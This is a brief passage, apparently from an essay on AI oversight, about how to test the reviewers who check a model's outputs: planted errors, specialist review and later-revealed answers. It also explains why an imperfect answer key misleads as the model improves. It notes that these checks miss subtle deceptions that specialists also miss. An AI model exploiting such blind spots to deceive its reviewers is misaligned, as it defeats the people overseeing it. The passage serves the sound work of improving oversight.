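Planted errors help a little in testing reviewers, because whoever plants an error knows the answer, but they show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Specialists can also spend a day on each of a few dozen cases that reviewers normally handle in minutes. Some answers become known later, as when a cancer appears after a clear mammogram. None of these methods works well for subtle deceptions that specialists would also miss, or for questions whose right answer reasonable people dispute.

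An imperfect answer key also gets less useful as the model improves. If the key is wrong on 2% of yes/no cases and the model is independently wrong on 1%, about two thirds of the model's apparent errors are mistakes in the key. A designer who trusts the test may send more cases to reviewers who share the key's mistakes.
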